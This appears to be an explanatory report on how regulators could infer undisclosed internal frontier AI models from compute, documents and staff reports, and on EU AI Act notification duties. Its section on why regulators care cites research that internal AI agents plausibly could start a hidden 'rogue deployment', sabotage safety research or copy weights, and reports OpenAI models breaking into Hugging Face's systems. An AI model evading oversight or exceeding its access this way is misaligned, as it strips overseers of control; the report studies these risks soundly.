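# Detecting an Undisclosed Internal AI Model from Indirect Evidence: Compute, Risk Documents, Staff Reports and the EU AI Act

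## What an undisclosed internal model is and why a regulator would have to infer it

An internal model is an AI model that only its developer can use. Every commercial AI model starts out as one, and some are never released. By November 2026, the strongest internal models were well ahead of the products on sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies were debating whether to keep releasing new frontier models at all.

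An internal model is undisclosed when the company has not told the regulator that it exists. This does not imply wrongdoing, since the company may have had no duty to disclose it. A regulator that nobody has told about the model must infer its existence from what it can learn about the company's chips, electricity use, published documents, staff, accidents and scientific results.

### From plan to release

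Before training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, a company sets a budget, settles on a design, collects text and other data, tests ideas on small models, and reserves chips and electricity for the main training run. Outsiders can often see the data centre being built, but they cannot tell which model it will train or whether it will mostly be used to answer customers' requests instead.

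Training is the process of adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Engineers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary addition or multiplication. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that much work, and 100,000 such chips would take about twelve days. News of a model seldom gets out at this stage, and when it does, it tends to come through the press. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*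 (2026) mentions that OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud".

Post-training turns the raw model into something people can work with. Developers reward the model for solving problems, following instructions and using tools, and train most versions to refuse dangerous requests. This produces many versions, some short-lived, including "helpful-only" ones that comply with any request.

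The next stage is internal deployment, when the company starts using the model in its own work, for example to write code or run experiments. From then on, the company needs chips for serving (running the trained model to answer requests) for as long as anyone uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model can gradually go from an experiment to something staff rely on, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A few outsiders sometimes get access to internal models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

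People outside a company normally learn about its new model when the company announces and releases it. The announcement usually comes with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks, and customers, researchers and rivals start trying the model at once. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to this practice of building models in secret and announcing them at launch, because it exposes the public to risks without its knowledge or consent.

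The wait before release has varied. According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten. Delaney and colleagues think the wait has since shortened, and cite the three weeks that METR, an outside group, had access to GPT-5 for safety testing before launch. Three weeks is a minimum, since OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for much longer.

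### Three kinds of internal model

Some internal models are awaiting release. The company briefs testers, signs up early customers and drafts announcements, which it would have no other reason to do. These preparations can leak, as when a misconfigured website exposed Anthropic's draft posts about Claude Mythos. Once the model launches, outsiders can also check their earlier guesses against its release date and test scores. A company may disclose such a model before releasing it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI revealed that it had a model able to reach gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition for school students, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives it as an example of a system that the public would not get for months.

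Other models are never meant for release. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its best model until then and that it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself). According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it routinely trains many exploratory versions of this sort. Such a model has no launch material to leak and no later system card to confirm a suspicion. Unless the company volunteers the information, as Anthropic did here, an outsider has to look for the computing work used to train and serve the model, or for output that the company's known models could not have produced.

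An internal variant of a released model is the hardest kind of undisclosed model to notice. Examples include helpful-only versions and "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data and keeps for its engineers. Such a variant may need little extra training, so there may be no second giant training run to find, and serving it looks much like serving the public version. Outsiders can test the public version to get a fair idea of the least the variant can do, but this doesn't show them how the two differ, which can matter. Delaney and colleagues would have companies report on a variant if it has fewer safety features than the released model, even when it is no more capable.

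*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which does not require that only the developer has access. It covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. That is sensible for deciding what companies should report, since a public model with write access to the training code may be as dangerous as a secret one. It suits detection less well, because a model on sale is already known to exist and only the company's use of it is hidden. This report therefore does not count a released model used inside its company as an internal model, but it does count a privately altered version of one.

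### Why companies use them and why regulators care

AI researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that a company that automates some of their work moves faster and can then automate more, so the leader tends to pull further ahead. Selling the model would give competitors the same help. Companies have been open about their aim of automating research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing a large majority of the code that the company put into production. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company judged its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

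Competition also pushes companies to release their models, because it is expensive to hold back a model that earns nothing. Buck argues that this pressure had shrunk the gap between what staff know and what outsiders know, and estimates that everything an employee learns at the company would give a well-connected researcher about two and a half months of foresight. Buck expected the gap to widen again if AI-assisted research gave one company a secure lead. In the situation Mills describes, companies are instead holding models back because they have struggled to make them safe enough to release, and some insiders would now keep the strongest models for internal use permanently.

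Holding a model back prevents outsiders from misusing it through a public product, but doesn't address the dangers inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, and with access to code, training systems and other models that no customer gets. Delaney and colleagues write that a misbehaving model or a disloyal employee could sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of the next model, use the model's abilities to build weapons or attack networks, or copy the weights elsewhere. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent these harms, because they can occur while the model is still internal.

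Some evidence supports the worry about the models themselves. The main finding of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside the four companies it studied plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, but the assessment covered the models of early 2026, and the companies have built stronger ones since.

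Stix and colleagues also raise a political concern: if research inside one company accelerated sharply, the company could gather economic and other power before any government noticed, leaving democratic institutions no time to respond. This argument is more speculative than the one about sabotage, since it depends on an acceleration that nobody has yet observed at that scale. Secrecy also matters most to this argument, because a regulator would have more reason to want early knowledge of a model that was rapidly improving its own successors than of a weak experimental one.

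### The AI Office and the information gap

In the European Union, the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as Claude, Gemini and the GPT series, can competently do a wide range of tasks. Obligations for such models under the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest obligations fall on providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute, the total FLOP used to train it, passes a set threshold. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules apply to a model used only inside the company that developed it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models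 and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open but favours the view that most such models are covered.

Even a regulator with clear authority would have trouble using it, for a reason Kwon and Casper set out. When a company releases a model, the authorities can learn about it without the company's help, because users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. An internal model has no users outside the company and no competitors examining it, so the authorities hear only what the company chooses to tell them.

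Ordinarily a regulator first establishes that an activity falls under its rules, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces. To take the first step with an AI model, it needs to know facts such as the training compute, the model's abilities and whether anyone is using it, but it has no power to demand those facts until it has taken that step. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the United States Congress. The bill would let the government request code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced models, but officials would have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill's requirements, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

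The problem is less circular for the largest companies. OpenAI and Google both sell general-purpose models in Europe, so the AI Office knows which companies to contact, but not which undisclosed model to ask about. New York's RAISE Act has the same limit. It requires large developers to register with the state every two years, but the resulting list of companies doesn't show what models they are running. The problem is fully circular for a developer that has never released anything, because the regulator may not even know the developer's name.

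Kwon and Casper also go too far when they write that internal deployment generates no external signals. It generates none from customers or markets, but a training run uses chips and electricity even if the company never announces the model, and people who work with a secret model change jobs, talk to reporters and publish results. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased research version of Claude, and the announcement made clear that the model existed. Such signals are hard to rely on because they are irregular, the company controls many of them, and most also have innocent explanations.

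### Existence, capability and duty

A suspicion about a hidden model usually combines several claims: that the model exists, that it is highly capable, and that the company had a duty to disclose it. These claims need different evidence.

Anthropic had confirmed that Model 2 existed, but its capability was hard to judge even with the company's own figures. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compared two of them. On a test of how far a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, a large jump. On a more general index it led by 1.5 points, and thezvi takes this to be about a month of ordinary progress, and probably an underestimate. Someone who had only the second figure would have thought the model unremarkable. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete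 tests no longer registered improvements.

Outsiders might establish from indirect evidence that a company has used an enormous amount of computing power on something it has not announced. That would be some evidence of a model, and might be evidence that the model had passed a legal threshold. It would be weak evidence of the model's ability, since large training runs sometimes disappoint and a small amount of post-training sometimes improves a model greatly. Even proof that the model was highly capable would not show that the company had broken the law by not disclosing it. That depends on what the AI Act requires, which a lawyer can work out before anyone has evidence against a particular company.

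## When EU law requires a company to disclose an internal model

The AI Act does not mention internal models, so any duty to disclose one has to follow from rules that legislators wrote with products in mind. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage the risks of using their own models internally. The main EU rule is Article 52(1), which requires the provider of a very large general-purpose AI model to notify the Commission about it. The article is fairly clear about what a company must do and when, but not about whether it applies to a model that the company never releases.

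### What Article 52(1) requires

A model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model meets this requirement once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks after the requirement is met or "it becomes known that it will be met".

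Because of those last words, the duty can arise before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies should estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run starts, since they reserve chips before then. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify. If it is under, they have to keep track of the total, because later training of the same model counts too.

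The notification can be short and should give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method behind it. The provider may argue at the same time, using measured or predicted test scores, that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the obligations of the strictest class apply while the Commission considers the argument. These obligations start when the model meets the condition, even if the provider doesn't notify the Commission. If the Commission finds out later, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the company.

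Outsiders cannot easily check which companies have notified the Commission. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but also to protect trade secrets, so the list may omit a model that the AI Office knows about.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appear to have left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems and did not change the Act's core requirements. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* marks amended passages, and none are marked in the notification article. The Act also lets the Commission change the number without new legislation, through a delegated act. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission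 had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is now low for a frontier company. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations passes it in about 28 hours. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended a threshold that would cover only the ten to twenty most advanced models. That would mean raising it regularly, since the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. But the 10²⁵ threshold would help a regulator who suspects that a leading company has an undisclosed new flagship, because the company would have little room to argue that the model was too small.

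### When a company "knows"

The two-week notification period can start when "it becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold, but a company becomes certain of this gradually. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer could be said to know, each with its own drawback as a trigger for notification.

| Point | When | What the developer knows | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, the most compute it could use | Very high uncertainty |
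| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough size, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Compute estimates still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design and settings that it has tried out on smaller models | The method may still change |
| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips, the training pipeline | Regulators have little time to prepare |
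| 5. Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use | Late for prevention |
| 6. Training completion | After a run of typically 2–6 months | The exact total | Too late for prevention |

They prefer the fourth point, when the company commits its resources. By then the company has run its scaling experiments, so it can estimate total compute with high confidence and support the estimate with the cluster's specifications, the expected chip efficiency, and the run's minimum and maximum duration. It has not yet spent most of the compute. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, but the estimate before pretraining in the guidelines comes at about the same time.

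Even this trigger can leave the AI Office uninformed until training is under way. A company that commits its chips a few days before training and then takes the full two weeks allowed for notification can notify well into the second week of the run. On a large cluster, the model may have passed the threshold by the second day. The notification would still come months before a typical run ends, early enough for the office to ask questions about the model before the company's staff start relying on it.

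The scheme works less well for companies that no longer train in distinct runs. A developer may keep updating one model indefinitely, or add a lot of post-training to an existing model. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should then arise when the company commits to a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period, or when it becomes reasonably certain that the old and new compute together will pass it. They also want regulators to define "reasonable certainty", because a company could otherwise delay notifying by claiming to be uncertain.

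### Which models the Act covers

All this applies only if the model is within the Act's scope. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, wherever the providers are based. Under Article 3(3), a provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the Union. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays.

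Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model those models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before a provider places them on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

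Taken literally, these provisions would leave little of the duty to notify early. Until release, the company would not be a provider, its model would not be a general-purpose AI model, and its training run would be exempt development work. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, addresses this by treating some duties, including notification, as covering the development of models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". The guidelines are consistent with this, since they date a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run and count everything the provider later does to the model as part of that life. Law firms have told clients to plan on that basis, as in Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025).

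A company that plans to release a model in Europe has a clear duty to tell the AI Office about it around the start of training, long before the public learns of it.

An internal variant of a released model, such as a helpful-only version or Google's in-house coding assistant, doesn't need its own notification under Article 52(1). The Commission considers it the same model as the released one because the same provider made both from one pretraining run. (Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, normally if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but this test doesn't apply to the original developer.) The provider's risk assessment should cover the variant, because the assessment has to continue throughout the model's life. But the AI Office could know all about the public version and never be notified of the internal one.

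The dispute is over models never meant for release, like Anthropic's Model 2. If the duty depends on the company's intentions, outsiders can rarely see them and the company can change them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines doesn't resolve this. It states in one answer that providers must notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", and in another that the duty concerns models "to be placed on the EU market".

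### The case for including internal deployment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later disclosed in a technical report that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Starting from this incident, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the EU AI Act may cover models that companies never release.

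*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out the legal argument in detail, starting with AI systems. A system combines a model with the software, tools and permissions that let it act on the world, and a model that writes code or runs experiments for a company's staff is almost always part of one. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". So a company that gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding agent has arguably put an AI system into service there.

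Pistillo finds other ways to bring internal systems within the Act. A company whose European staff use the agent may be a "deployer", since the Act defines deploying as using a system under one's authority. Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems run abroad if people use their output in the Union, for instance when European staff work with research that an agent produced in California. A more ambitious argument is that "in the course of a commercial activity" might include use in the provider's own business, as another EU regulation, from 2023, defines the phrase. On that reading, a company could place a model on the market without giving it to anyone else.

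Article 52(1), however, concerns models. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider integrates it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. The company then counts as the model's provider and has to notify. Kwon and Casper accept this reading and think it would extend the duty to most of the general-purpose models that companies use operationally.

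Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying others with a product or service, as long as this doesn't affect people's rights. The European Commission, in its questions and answers, takes a further condition from the same recital, that the model must not be one with systemic risk. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk. On the Commission's reading, the exception could therefore cover a company that sorts invoices with a modest model, but it wouldn't help a frontier developer.

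The Act's purpose is another argument for applying it to internal models. Pistillo points out that if general-purpose models and the systems built on them fell outside the Act whenever they stayed inside a company, the Act would cover the company's weaker, specialised internal systems but exempt the most capable ones.

The research exemptions look narrower on this reading. Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) applies only before any deployment, internal or external, because recital 25 requires compliance once a company puts the resulting system into service. Article 2(6) requires a purely scientific purpose, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production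 as product development. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it misbehaves would be science, while improving the pipeline that trains commercial models would be product development.

The analogy is weak, as Pistillo partly concedes. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific but far larger than laboratory scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded applied research as scientific. The words "specifically developed" are a better reason to think Article 2(6) will rarely help a frontier company, since a general-purpose model is seldom built for one purpose.

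### The case for leaving it out

The narrower reading excludes purely internal use unless it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. The wording of Article 2(1)(a) supports this reading. It covers AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, but general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Because both phrases appear in the same sentence, this suggests that the legislators left the second out for models deliberately. "Supply" also normally implies that somebody else receives the thing. Pistillo admits that stretching the word to cover a company's own business use is hard to reconcile with the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and removes most of the difference between the two phrases.

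Recital 97 may be too weak to close this gap. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot override one. Pistillo relies on this rule, citing several judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, to reject a different recital that would have widened the research exemption. A company could similarly argue that if keeping a model in-house is not "supply" under Article 3(10), recital 97 cannot make it so. The rule would also weaken the recital's exception for internal processes, but the company wouldn't need that exception if it had placed nothing on the market.

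Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model that runs experiments for a company's researchers is "used for research" in ordinary English, and if the company never releases it, the period before market placement never ends. Supporters of the wider reading can reply that the exclusion is meant for models still under development, and that recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. An internal model that also reviews security or answers staff questions about contracts would fail that test. This reply is reasonable, but it again uses a recital to narrow the words of an article.

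The guidelines also give the narrower reading some support. The European Commission lists nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve making it available to outsiders, such as through an app, a download or a cloud service. The ninth is a model that a company uses in its own internal processes, if these are "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affect the rights of people in the Union. If all internal use counted, the Commission would have had no reason to include these conditions. The list also has no separate entry for internal models with systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier questions and answers.

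The list gives only examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that followed them would have a respectable defence.

Whether internal deployment counts as placing a model on the market affects more than the notification. Kwon and Casper explain that, under the Code of Practice, a company owes the AI Office a detailed report on a model when it places that model on the market. If internal deployment doesn't count, the AI Office gets the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents, but no account of what the internal model can do.

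The wider reading seems slightly stronger for a model above the threshold that staff in the Union use every day. The Court of Justice considers a law's purpose as well as its wording, and it would be odd for rules about the most dangerous models to depend on whether those models have customers. The wording is still a serious obstacle to this reading, and a company could reject it in good faith. The case for a duty to disclose is much weaker when nobody in the Union uses the model.

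### One model under both readings

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold, and has no plans to release it. Only staff in the United States use it. They use it to write code and test ideas for the company's next product, a separately pretrained model that the company will sell in Europe.

On the narrower reading, the company has no duty to notify the Commission about the first model. Nobody in the Union receives it, and Article 3(63) excludes it because the company uses it for development. It isn't essential to providing the product either, since the finished product runs without it. The company must notify the Commission about the second model once it knows that model will pass the threshold. That notification would give the second model's training compute but needn't mention the first model.

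The wider reading is hard to apply because the company has put an AI system into service for its own use, but not "in the Union". The Commission says that models with systemic risk get no exception for internal processes, but the underlying rule still requires a system that the company has marketed or put into service. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used in the Union. It looks more promising, because code is a kind of output and Europeans will use a product that contains it. But extending it to the duties for models depends on recital 97, which also requires such a system.

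The best remaining argument relies on the ninth example in the guidelines. If the internal model wrote most of the product's code, or generated training data the product needed, the company arguably used it for a process essential to something it provides to others. The European Commission does not specify where such a process must take place. However, "essential for providing" more naturally describes a model that keeps a service running, such as one that screens customers' requests, and the company's engineers could perhaps have written the code themselves, only more slowly. Under another rule in the guidelines, a model first supplied outside the Union counts as placed on the Union market once another company builds it into a system sold or put into service there, but this product contains the internal model's output, not the model itself.

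The company therefore probably has no duty to notify, although the AI Office could plausibly argue otherwise if the product depends heavily on the internal model.

Small changes to the facts would alter the answer. If the product is the internal model after further training, the European Commission regards the two as one model. A company that planned this from the start should have notified the Commission around the beginning of pretraining, on either reading. If it decided later, the two-week deadline would presumably run from that decision. The answer is less clear if the product is a smaller model trained to imitate the internal one, because the Commission mentions this technique, distillation, among those that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the company gives even one team in Dublin access to the internal model, it has arguably put a system into service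 in the Union, so its duty to notify could depend on where the staff with access work.

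## Compute accounting: estimating what a company's chips are doing

A regulator looking for an undisclosed internal model could start with the company's chips. Training a frontier model occupies a large number of them for weeks or months, and outsiders can estimate roughly how many each large company has. In compute accounting, an analyst estimates all the work a company's chips did over some period, then subtracts the work that went into serving customers, training known models and running experiments to get the residual compute. A large residual would suggest that the company had used its chips for something it had not announced.

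With the data available in late 2026, compute accounting could reveal only an enormous hidden effort, because the errors in its estimates are many times larger than a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The calculation

The total comes from multiplying four numbers:

total work = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed, which manufacturers publish, is the number of operations per second it could perform in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves on useful work. It is well below 100 per cent in practice, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some stand idle after a failure.

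Take an illustrative company with 500,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is about the rating of Nvidia's H100 chip for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips run at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they do

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 0.7 per cent of that total. A 20 per cent error in the analyst's estimate of it would be about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 27 such runs.

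The analyst then subtracts the work that has a known purpose:

residual compute = total work − serving − known training runs − experiments

If the company had no hidden model and every estimate were exact, the residual would be zero. In practice, each estimate has some error, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another usually gives a more uncertain result.

### Counting the chips

No leading AI company publishes a full count of its chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers. The most detailed public estimates are in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. It covers five companies at the end of 2025 and gives their totals in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed.

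| Company | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 30% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 22% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 31% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 7% |

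If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, we can calculate the standard error, the typical size of a random error, from the width of each range. The illustrative company, with 500,000 chips, would be smaller than any of the five.

The estimate of OpenAI's chips starts from electricity, because only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the chips it added in a given year should match the mix that Nvidia sold shortly before. The sales figures come from a database, described in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, that draws on financial reports and company disclosures. Splitting the added power among the chip types, then dividing each share by the power that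 one chip of that type needs in a working server, gives the number of chips.

Every step introduces some error. OpenAI seems to have rounded its power figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. Epoch AI allows a 10 per cent chance that the figures include cooling and other building loads, which would leave less power for the chips. New chips come into use between about six weeks and six months after they are sold, and this delay affects the estimate because newer chips do more work per watt.

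OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing provides a check on the power method. For the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the power method's 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. The ranges overlap, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the 2024 gap is larger than the 20 per cent error in the illustration, even though OpenAI is the company that has disclosed the most.

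The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main figure for its capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an OpenAI memo to its own investors, so it may understate how much Anthropic had. That figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

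Records of individual data centres, including satellite images, can narrow estimates of how many chips a company uses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, at an Indiana campus it built for Anthropic. A second site in Mississippi probably adds about 200,000 H100 equivalents, but Anthropic may not be its only user. A building's size and equipment are fairly good evidence of how many chips it holds, but much poorer evidence of who rents them.

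It is hard to estimate what Google's and Meta's chips are doing because the companies divide them among their AI laboratories, cloud customers and older businesses such as advertising. The two companies own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI finds it unclear whether their laboratories use even half of it. If Google moved chips from advertising to a secret model, an outside count of its chips would not change.

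These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If Anthropic's chip count grew as fast as its spending, it would rise by about 40 per cent in 90 days. An analyst who used the count from the first day would underestimate the work done in that period by about a sixth.

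### Speed and utilisation

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rating for its H100 equivalents. An analyst who multiplied Epoch's chip counts by that rating would mistakenly double the total if the company had trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

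Utilisation is harder to know from outside. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The illustration used 35 per cent, the top of that range. At 15 per cent, the same 500,000 chips would do 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, less than half as much.

Denain and Wu put the chance that utilisation falls below their range at one in ten, and the chance that it falls above at the same. This implies a standard error of about a third for utilisation. Combining that with the 16 per cent error in OpenAI's chip count gives a total error of about 37 per cent. The range may be too wide for an American company, since the Chinese companies' chips had slower memory and connections than the H100, but the 20 per cent in the illustration still looks optimistic.

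Counting chip-hours instead of operations avoids part of the problem. The illustrative company has 1.08 billion chip-hours available in 90 days, whatever its utilisation, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation takes about 8 million of them. The analyst still has to assume a utilisation to convert each known training run into chip-hours, but known runs are a small part of the total, so an error in that assumption affects the estimate less.

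By the same conversion, a run at the EU threshold would cost about $16 million at $2 a chip-hour, a price within the range that Denain and Wu use. That is less than 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### Subtracting the known work

Serving is the easiest use to check, because it appears in company accounts. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving and research and development. Newer figures for Anthropic come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyses the figures for the first half of the year. In that period, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion (27 per cent) on serving paying customers.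 Free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion (66 per cent) for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

The prospectus does not divide that 66 per cent between training and research, or disclose the share of each type of chip. It describes Anthropic's computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The figures are also costs, which are an imperfect guide to the amount of computing done. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic buys short-term computing power at a higher price per unit, so a dollar spent on serving may buy less computing than a dollar spent on research.

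The best recent figures on the split between training and experiments come from Denain and Wu in March 2026. They compare the cost of the final training runs behind released models with a company's total spending on research and development compute. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 9.6 per cent. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, based on total spending from their share prospectuses. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the estimated cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

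If the same shares held at Anthropic in 2026, final training runs would have used between 6 and 15 per cent of its compute. At least half of the total would have gone to experiments, data generation, abandoned models and internal use. These figures are a rough extrapolation from other companies and earlier years, but nobody outside Anthropic has a much better estimate.

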